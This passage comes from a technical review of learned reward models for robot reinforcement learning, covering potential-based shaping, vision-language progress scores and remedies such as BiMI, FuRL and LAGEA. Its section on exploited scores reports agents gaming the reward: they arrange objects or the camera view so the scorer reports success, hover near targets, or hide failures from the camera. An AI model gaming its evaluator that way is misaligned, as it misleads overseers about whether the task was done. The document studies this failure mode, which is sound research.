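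Much of the improvement in these figures may come from warnings about common mistakes, which the model received only when it revised, rather than from revision itself. In a fairer comparison, the model got the same warnings, including one about accumulating rewards, before its first attempt. The success rate for first attempts was then 79.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used in the main experiment, and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision brought no statistically significant improvement in any of the six combinations of three language models and two tasks.

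The flag also raises false alarms. On another task, KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in 71% of episodes with the flag and 100% without it, though with only three runs each. In simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the flag appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A high reward with few successes can also mean that an agent has learned to fetch the key but not yet to open the door.

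### Rewarding only new records

Some designers use different reward formulas for different parts of a task. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards some movements by the change in a progress measure. These rewards sum to the measure's final value minus its initial value. For climbing, the robot earns a reward for each new centimetre of height and keeps that reward if it falls, but a fall brings a separate penalty and ends the episode. The designers also avoided rewarding every step with the bulb in its socket, because the robot could then earn more by letting the episode run than by finishing it.

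*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of new records to a learned score. The system uses one video of a successful attempt instead of an instruction. It cuts the video into short clips, and a network finds the clip that most resembles the robot's latest movements. That clip's position in the video measures the robot's progress. The robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a later position than any before, if the network is confident in the match.

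Because every record earns the same amount, an arm that matches 80 clips in turn earns 80, while an arm that skips from the first clip to the 80th earns 1. A policy could therefore earn more by moving in small stages. *APEX* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to climb onto high platforms, instead penalises every step that sets no new record. A robot could avoid that penalty by creeping forward. *APEX* presents this as an advantage because the reward doesn't encourage rushing, but the reward alone also gives little incentive to finish soon.

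Yang and colleagues compared their reward with a version that gives the robot the raw similarity to the best-matching clip at every step. The raw version did worse across nine simulated tasks, with five runs per task. The two versions differ in what they measure as well as in their formula, so the result isn't direct evidence against raw scores. For example, the raw version may give a high reward to an arm that hasn't moved, because that arm closely resembles the first clip.

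They also used the same record-based formula to calculate how much reward five models would give one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth. With RARM, the failure earned half as much as the success. With the other four models, it earned between 82% and 97% as much, including 88% for Robometer. Two videos are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that the formula, which stops the robot from earning more by waiting, can still give a failed attempt nearly all the progress reward of a successful one.

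### What potential-based shaping leaves in place

Potential-based shaping takes back the reward for a failed attempt and ensures that the agent gains nothing by looping or waiting, but a flawed score can still lead the agent to the wrong place.

Suppose the arm hovers over the red button, which has no effect, and the model scores this position at 0.8 and every position around it at 0.3. As with the reversed potentials in the corridor, a Q-learning agent leaves only once its estimated value of staying has fallen far enough. This takes about 99 steps of hovering, even if each new estimate replaces the old one. In a large space, the agent may find many such positions.

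A training run can end before the agent ever reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko report that with the sparse reward alone, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, while many others never reached it and learned nothing. Their potential-based reward made the first success more likely, but learning was still slower and less reliable in the simulated kitchen than in Meta-World. Until the first success, the agent learns only from the progress score, so if training stops before then, the arm may well end up near a high-scoring position.

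### When the score is the only reward

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal for the task reward, so it helps only if the agent also receives a task reward. If the agent trains on potential-based rewards alone and the terminal potential is zero, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀) and is therefore optimal, including one that never moves the arm.

If the terminal potential is not zero, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return, so the agent earns reward for how the last state looks. If a gripper that covers the green button gets the same score as one that has pressed it, the agent has no reason to press it. If the agent can end the episode early, it also gains by reaching a convincing last state sooner.

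Leaving out γ preserves some signal. Suppose episodes never end, hovering scores 0.8, and holding the button down scores 1. Starting from the hovering position, potential-based shaping gives both behaviours a discounted return of −0.8. The plain difference, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), gives 0 for hovering and 0.2 for holding the button down. The part of the reward that breaks policy invariance is therefore the only part that favours pressing the button.

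Recent systems use different forms of reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds a potential-based reward to the environment's own reward. *Grana* (2026) uses plain differences in progress to learn from recorded attempts. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) tests plain differences alone and with a reward for success.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against using the plain difference in score as the reward, because that difference includes a small reward for the raw score, which favours staying in high-scoring states. The paper's derivation assumes that episodes never end. If pressing the button raises the score from 0.8 to 1 and ends the episode, pressing earns 0.2 and hovering at 0.8 earns 0, so the formula alone does not make hovering the better choice.

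The danger is greater when the press can fail. Suppose a failed press lowers the score to 0.3, and the arm needs 20 steps to bring it back to 0.8. The agent loses 0.5 immediately and later regains 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.41, for a net loss of about 0.09. With no task reward, pressing is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 31% of the time. A task reward of 1 lowers this threshold to about 7%. With both the task reward and potential-based shaping, pressing is better than hovering forever if it has any chance of success.

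Tan and colleagues tested the difference on three real-robot tasks. The robot succeeded in 85.0% of attempts with their potential-based reward and 41.3% with a version that was not potential-based. They report that with the altered version, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there, as one would expect from an agent that avoids risky final movements. But the drop is surprisingly large for a missing discount factor, and would be easier to explain if the altered version had also lost its separate reward for success.

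That reward for success also comes from the progress model. The robot receives 1 when its estimated progress reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch it. Policy invariance preserves the policies that are best at reaching an estimate of 0.95, whether or not the robot has finished the task. The estimates in *Robo-Dopamine* seem to have been good enough in practice, since the full system succeeded in 95.2% of attempts across eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for a method with a sparse reward.

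In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) train agents on a progress score with no task reward, demonstrations or success labels. Their vision-language model reasons in words about the video and estimates progress, and the agent receives that estimate as a raw score within set limits. They also tried potential-based shaping but found the raw score sufficient. This makes sense if episodes continue after success, because holding the button down then earns more per step than hovering, as long as the model scores both positions correctly.

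With this reward, agents starting from random movements reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The raw score can therefore work as a reward. It causes problems when success stops any further reward, as in the button example, or when the model scores an unfinished state as highly as a finished one.

### Learned scores that agents exploited

The same experiments included many cases of the latter. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-5 to score progress, agents reached 50% success on only seven tasks, and with Gemini-3-Pro they did so on only five. To find out why, the researchers compared the highest progress each model predicted during an attempt with the highest reward the agent actually achieved. On many failed tasks, predicted progress was high and true success was close to zero.

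They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. Agents had learned to arrange objects or the camera's view so that the scoring model reported success. The models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one that had grasped it. Imagined success was the main error in 42% of the cases reviewed for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini-3-Pro, compared with 9% for SOLE-R1. The sample is small, and a single bad frame can make predicted progress peak, but both methods point to the same problem.

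In one test, the researchers removed the real failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data and kept only successful videos, some with sections played backwards. Agents then learned to hover near the target, line up with it or hide their failure from the camera, and the model scored this as progress.

Agents trained with the full SOLE-R1 model also hovered near objects or tapped handles without moving them on some failed tasks, but their scores stayed low. These agents had too little signal to learn from and were not exploiting the reward. Hovering looks much the same on video in both cases, so an engineer has to check the score to see whether hovering is being rewarded.

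In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged at each step whether a robot had completed its task, and the agent trained on these judgements alone. On the Assemble-Nut task, the predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed it. The researchers discovered this by comparing the predictions with the environment's true reward, without which the learning curve would have looked like success.

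Giving a reward only once, at the end of an attempt, removes the incentive to hover for many steps, but the score can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to score a video of an attempt to move a toy monkey onto a towel. The model gave the attempt 5 out of 5, even though the video ended with the monkey held above the towel.

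## How errors in the score mislead the agent, and the remedies tried

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also made the opposite mistake when it gave a robot only 2 out of 5 for pulling a drawer open as instructed. This is a false negative, a reward that is too low for correct behaviour. The monkey held above the towel earned a false positive, a reward for behaviour that does not carry out the instruction. Lee and colleagues consider both harmful, since false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour and false negatives weaken the signal for the right one.

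Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They studied this after noticing that agents with language rewards often learned less than agents rewarded for exploring.

### Altered recordings and instructions

Their score is the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for a camera frame and one for the instruction, both produced by CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Their version of PixL2R receives only the current frame. A second model, ELLM-, compares the instruction with the change across several frames. The researchers trained both further on expert recordings, with 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and the survival game Crafter but only about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

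They then altered matching pairs so that the behaviour no longer fitted the instruction. The table translates the alterations to the robot arm.

| Alteration | Equivalent for the arm |
|---|---|
| Reverse the recording | The arm backs away from a pressed button |
| Negate the instruction | "Do not press the green button" |
| Swap the order of two tasks | The arm opens the drawer first, though the instruction puts the button first |
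| Cut off one task | The instruction names the button and the drawer, but the recording ends after the press |

The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though their training data had included similar pairs as mismatches. Huang and colleagues point to two weaknesses: sentences that share most of their words, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", get similar vectors although they require different results, and the similarity changes little when a step is missing or out of order.

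The test is less convincing in the cases where the researchers shortened the instruction instead of the recording, so that the agent did two tasks and the instruction named only one. If the instruction is to press the green button, an arm that presses it and then opens the drawer has still done what was asked, so a high score is reasonable.

### Agents that learned less with a language reward

The researchers trained PPO agents on three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents followed a walkthrough of 97 instructions. In Minigrid, they had to touch at least three objects in a set order across nine rooms. In Crafter, they followed a fixed list of instructions for getting a diamond.

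At every step, the agent received the similarity itself as a reward. Once the rewards for one instruction added up to 2, the next instruction became active. An agent could therefore advance through the walkthrough by collecting rewards for instructions it had never carried out.

For comparison, other agents used DEIR, which rewards observations the agent has not encountered before. The measure in the table combines the success rates on all subtasks. Higher is better, but the scales differ between games.

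| Reward added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R variant | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R variant and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The language reward did the clearest damage in Minigrid. Adding the PixL2R variant to DEIR cut the result from 55.5 to 17.3, below plain PPO's 24.9, so the language reward more than cancelled the benefit of DEIR's exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the variant was only 6% below plain PPO, and no agent came close to finishing the game.

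The Crafter results are less informative about errors in the score. Huang and colleagues found that the fixed instructions themselves held the agent back because they did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Even an accurate score would have rewarded the agent for following a poor plan.

The researchers mapped where agents received rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected reward across large parts of the room, including while falling off cliffs. They also favoured easy movements, such as walking in one direction, over the well-timed actions that the instructions required. Minigrid also had many false negatives, in which agents reached the right object but got no reward, so false positives alone cannot explain the poor result there. The researchers suspect that the game's plain shapes don't look enough like the photographs in CLIP's training data.

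### How a 2% error rate can produce mostly false rewards

Huang and colleagues report that the PixL2R variant reached a precision of 98% on test pairs in Crafter, meaning that 98% of the pairs it accepted were real matches. They attribute the poor learning results to the unfamiliar situations that agents get into. But precision can fall even if the model stays as accurate as it was in the test.

A model can have high precision on a test set with many successes and still give mostly false rewards to an agent that rarely succeeds. Suppose that half of the test pairs match, the model accepts 98% of those, and its precision is 98%. It then accepts about 2% of the mismatches. An agent that is still learning might complete the instruction on one step in 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, the model would accept about one success and 20 failures, so roughly 95% of the rewards would be false.

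The precision may also be lower than 98%. The same table gives recall, the share of real matches that the model accepted, as 98%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, should then be about 0.98, but the table gives 0.76. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, unless the researchers averaged the measures differently.

### False positives against false negatives

To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned model with a program that could read the game's internal state. In one version, the program stopped rewarding x% of the subgoals. In the other, it rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' final performance more than the missing rewards did.

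However, the same percentage can mean very different numbers of errors for the two agents. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and five subgoals. At 20%, the first agent misses one reward, while the second can collect 200 false rewards worth 20 in total. The test therefore shows that scattered false rewards are harmful, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) made a similar comparison by flipping rewards with a chosen probability, either from negative to positive or from positive to negative. False positives again harmed learning more than false negatives did.

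A likely reason false positives do more harm than false negatives is that there are more of them. An agent misses the goal far more often than it reaches it, so the same error rate produces many more false positives. Average rewards do not explain the difference. If the rewards are −1 and 1 and the error rate is 20%, false positives raise the average reward for missing the goal to −0.6, and false negatives lower the average reward for reaching it to 0.6. In both cases, reaching the goal is better by 1.6.

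In a further test, Huang and colleagues had agents find the exit in a three-room part of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most of the agents also received a novelty reward from a method called RND. A larger area under the learning curve means the agent learned to reach the exit sooner.

| Reward added to PPO | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
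| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and instruction reward that includes near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and instruction reward in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

A perfect instruction reward enabled plain PPO to find the exit, but more slowly than a novelty reward alone. The walkthrough's route went down a ladder and over a conveyor belt, while the novelty-seeking agent discovered that it could jump straight to a rope. Adding the perfect reward to novelty did not significantly improve performance, and adding either faulty version significantly worsened it.

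The worst version rewarded agents for following instructions in any order. Agents kept trying to carry out the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. They could have earned more by following the instructions in order, but most never discovered this in the time available.

The version with near misses gave a small reward anywhere within a certain distance of the target, so an agent could earn it while falling past the right spot. Progress rewards deliberately do something similar. Huang and colleagues define a false positive as any reward for behaviour that has not fulfilled the instruction, so even an accurate progress score of 0.8 for an arm above the green button would count as a false positive. They accept that rewarding partial success can help exploration if the reward stays conservative.

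### Why an overestimate can do more harm

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which the language score is an estimate h(s) of the best return the agent can still obtain from state s. If the score wrongly indicates that the agent has fetched the key, h(s) is too high, because the agent will have to go back for it.

They use a framework that Cheng and others published in 2021. The agent receives an extra reward of (1 − β)γh(s′), where β is between 0 and 1, and discounts later rewards by βγ instead of γ. The lower discount factor is what allows a wrong estimate to change the best policy, as in World Potential Model. Part of the resulting loss has an upper bound proportional to the sum of two terms:

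- the amount by which h is too low, added up along the best policy's route
- the amount by which h is too high, added up along the agent's own route.

If the score for a far corner of the table is too low, the error does not enter the first term, because the best route to the green button never goes there. But if the score for the red button is too high, the error enters the second term whenever the agent goes there. The error also makes the agent more likely to go there, so it can increase its own effect.

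The feedback is plausible, but the proof does not establish that overestimates are always worse, because it compares upper bounds and the actual loss can be far below them. The proof also requires h to be "pessimistic", meaning that in every state, some action has an expected reward plus γh(s′) of at least h(s). Huang and colleagues show that an overestimate can break this condition and claim that false negatives leave the bound intact.

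A false negative can also break the condition. For example, if γ = 0.9 and an arm is one move away from the position where it can press the green button, the correct estimates are 0.9 for its current position and 1 for the next. If the score for the next position is mistakenly 0, moving there appears to be worth 0 and staying put appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both below the current position's estimate of 0.9.

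### Random noise and repeated errors

These findings only seem to conflict with LEARN's noise test, because random noise averages out and repeated errors do not. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 1,000 visits to the same place is typically within about 0.03 of zero. If a model scores the red button 0.8 too high on every visit, the average error remains 0.8.

The reward formulas differ as well. LEARN rewarded changes in the score, so a noisy potential that raised one reward could lower the next. Huang and colleagues used no potential-based rewards in their experiments, so their results show what can happen when an agent receives a faulty similarity score directly, but not how much of the damage a potential-based reward would have prevented. With a terminal potential of zero, an agent could not have kept any reward for falling off a cliff and ending the episode, though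 a wrong potential could still have led it to the cliff.

The results don't count directly against the original PixL2R, which used three cameras, trained its network from scratch and received the whole attempt so far. The variant's lack of history matters in Minigrid, where a single frame cannot show which objects the agent touched earlier. ELLM- received several frames and did somewhat better than the PixL2R variant, but both did worse than plain PPO.

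### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), changes the reward in two ways. The agent earns nothing until the similarity reaches a threshold. It then earns a single reward, and the next instruction becomes active. The size of that reward is

max(1 − p, 0),

where p is the share of steps on which the similarity for this instruction was above the threshold in the previous round of training. If the score for "climb down the ladder" was above the threshold on 60% of steps, the reward is only 0.4. A signal that appeared on 2% of steps brings 0.98.

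They choose the threshold from the scores of known matches, so that at least 90% of real matches should pass. (The printed pseudocode would let only about 10% pass, but the recall figures of 95% and above fit the description in the text.) This threshold limits false negatives but guarantees nothing about false positives, because it is set without any examples of failure. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) likewise argue in *Position* that it is extremely difficult to control how often a robot reward model accepts failures when only successful examples are available.

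| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixL2R variant | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| With threshold and one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| With full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the agent's result and put it well ahead of plain PPO. In Crafter, the deduction for frequent signals hurt performance, because the agent has to drink repeatedly to survive and the deduction penalizes frequent signals whether they are right or wrong.

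Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 67% for the PixL2R variant, but this is relative to the faulty reward. Compared with DEIR alone, which explores without language, BiMI with DEIR was 53% better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about equal in Minigrid and 44% worse in Crafter. BiMI therefore removed the harm from the faulty reward in Minigrid but left most of it in Crafter.

BiMI also drops the graded score. With a single instruction such as "press the green button", the arm would earn nothing until the model judged the task complete, so the reward would be sparse again. The method needs a walkthrough with many short instructions to guide the agent along the way.

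A higher threshold can also help a model that only judges success. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to decide whether a robot has succeeded, but the model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic. Accepting an attempt only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives among 40 human-labelled attempts. This requires almost nothing extra, but it rejects some real successes and cannot catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

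### FuRL: adapting the score to the agent's own attempts

Another approach corrects the score with evidence from the agent's training. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began with an agent that received the task reward plus 0.05 times a raw similarity score from LIV. When the task was to open a door, the arm moved to where the gripper should end up after opening it, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never succeeded.

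FuRL adds a small network to each of LIV's two outputs, one for the image and one for the instruction, and leaves LIV itself unchanged. The small networks train on pairs of frames from the agent's own attempts. A frame from a successful attempt should score higher than a frame from a failed one by at least a margin δ. The loss is

max(0, score of the failed frame − score of the successful frame + δ).

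With a margin of δ = 0.1, a failed frame scored 0.8 and a successful one scored 0.7 give a loss of 0.2, so training lowers the first score and raises the second. A similar loss makes later frames of a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. If the arm learns to hover over the red button, those frames are added to the failed examples and training lowers their score.

The labels are rough because failed attempts contain good moments. When the arm is directly above the green button, the frame looks much the same whether the arm goes on to press the button or misses it, but the loss raises the frame's score if the attempt succeeds and lowers it if the attempt fails.

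The method also needs at least one success to learn from. Fu and colleagues therefore add a second agent that trains on the task reward alone. The two agents take turns within an episode, so the second can move the arm away from places where the first would stay. Before the first success, FuRL can also score frames by how closely they resemble a picture of the finished task.

The table gives success rates on ten Meta-World tasks with fixed goals, averaged over five runs.

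| Method | Pressing a button | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 37% |
| Raw score added | 0% | 28% |
| Raw score and second agent | 60% | 54% |
| FuRL without the goal picture | 80% | 70% |
| FuRL | 100% | 76% |

The agent performed worse with the raw score than with no score. FuRL's second agent accounts for the largest improvement, 26 percentage points, and adapting the score adds another 16. When Fu and colleagues removed the second agent, the arm failed completely at the button and door tasks. Correcting the score therefore helps little while the arm is stuck and has no successes to compare with its failures.

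Adapting the score helped less when goals changed between attempts. The average success rate rose from 57.4% with the raw score and second agent to 64.6% with FuRL. No version solved the two tasks that involve picking up an object and placing or inserting it.

Huang and colleagues think that training a large model further while the agent learns takes too much computation. FuRL avoids most of that computation by training only the two small networks. A more serious limitation is that it needs a reliable task reward to separate successes from failures. A sensor in the green button could provide this reward, but no such reward is available if the score itself has to determine success. The two networks also work for only one task, so an engineer has to train new ones for the next.

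### Showing the scoring model real failures

One remedy that requires no further training is to put examples of failure in the model's prompt. Tian and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 score videos of robots. They measured how often it agreed with human evaluators about which of two attempts was better.

Descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for each moment of a failed video, and accuracy then rose by about 10%. Accuracy on tool use had started only modestly above chance, so many errors remained.

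Tian and colleagues' method requires recorded failures and human judgements for each task. To get the moment-by-moment scores, they asked the model to score each pair of attempts ten times and kept scores that agreed with the human preference. The test measures how well the model ranks finished attempts, not whether an agent could still exploit it during training.

The ranking method may also exaggerate some errors. Tian and colleagues add up the scores across all frames, so a slow failure can have a higher total than a quick success even if each frame's score is sensible.

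### LAGEA: reducing the shaping as success rises

The engineer can also leave the score as it is and make it count for less over time. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, do this in a system that builds on FuRL. After each attempt, a vision-language model names the main error, such as a failed grasp or a wrong angle of approach, and suggests a fix. The shaping reward depends on how the agent's frames change in their similarity to the goal and to this feedback. Its weight is

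ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P),

where P measures progress from 0 to 1. It is the larger of two numbers: a running average of the success rate, and the square of the share of steps on which the goal score rose. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.5 at P = 0 and 0.2 at P = 0.75.

Fading helps an agent that already succeeds sometimes, because a false score then has less influence on the rest of its training. It does not help an agent that has never succeeded. For example, an arm hovering over the red button has a success rate of 0 and a score that is not rising, so the shaping keeps its full weight. Since ρ_min is above zero, some of the error remains even at the end of training.

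LAGEA calculates changes in potential and passes each one through tanh, which compresses large changes more than small ones. As a result, rises and falls of the same total size can fail to cancel. Ignoring discounting and using a scale of 1, ten rises of 0.1 add 10 × tanh(0.1) ≈ 1.00 to the reward, while a single fall of 1 subtracts tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. An arm that approaches slowly and backs away quickly therefore gains about 0.24 per round.

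Chowdhury and colleagues tested what happens without the fading, and what happens if the agent receives the similarities instead of their changes. The table gives success rates over three runs.

| Task | Full LAGEA | Constant weight | Similarities instead of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button, varying position | 93% | 13% | 30% |
| Push an object, fixed goal | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Open a drawer, varying position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
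| Open a door, varying position | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Open a drawer, fixed position | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Open a door, fixed position | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fading the shaping reward made a large difference on the button task, some difference on pushing and none on the other four tasks. The button result is hard to interpret, because removing any of the system's main parts reduced success on that task to between 10% and 33%. An agent with no shaping reward succeeded 33% of the time, more often than the one with constant shaping, but three runs are too few to tell the two apart.

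On the ten Meta-World tasks, LAGEA averaged 80% with fixed goals and 70.4% with varying ones, compared with 76% and 64.6% for FuRL. The FuRL figures exactly match those in its own paper, so they probably come from there and not from new runs under the same conditions.

Fading adds no computation, but it needs a task reward to measure success. The rest of LAGEA requires a picture of the goal and a call to a vision-language model after every attempt. Training with LAGEA still took about as long as with FuRL, 92 minutes on average compared with 95, because the agent needed fewer steps. But learning to press a button in a fixed position took 162 minutes with LAGEA and 100 with FuRL.
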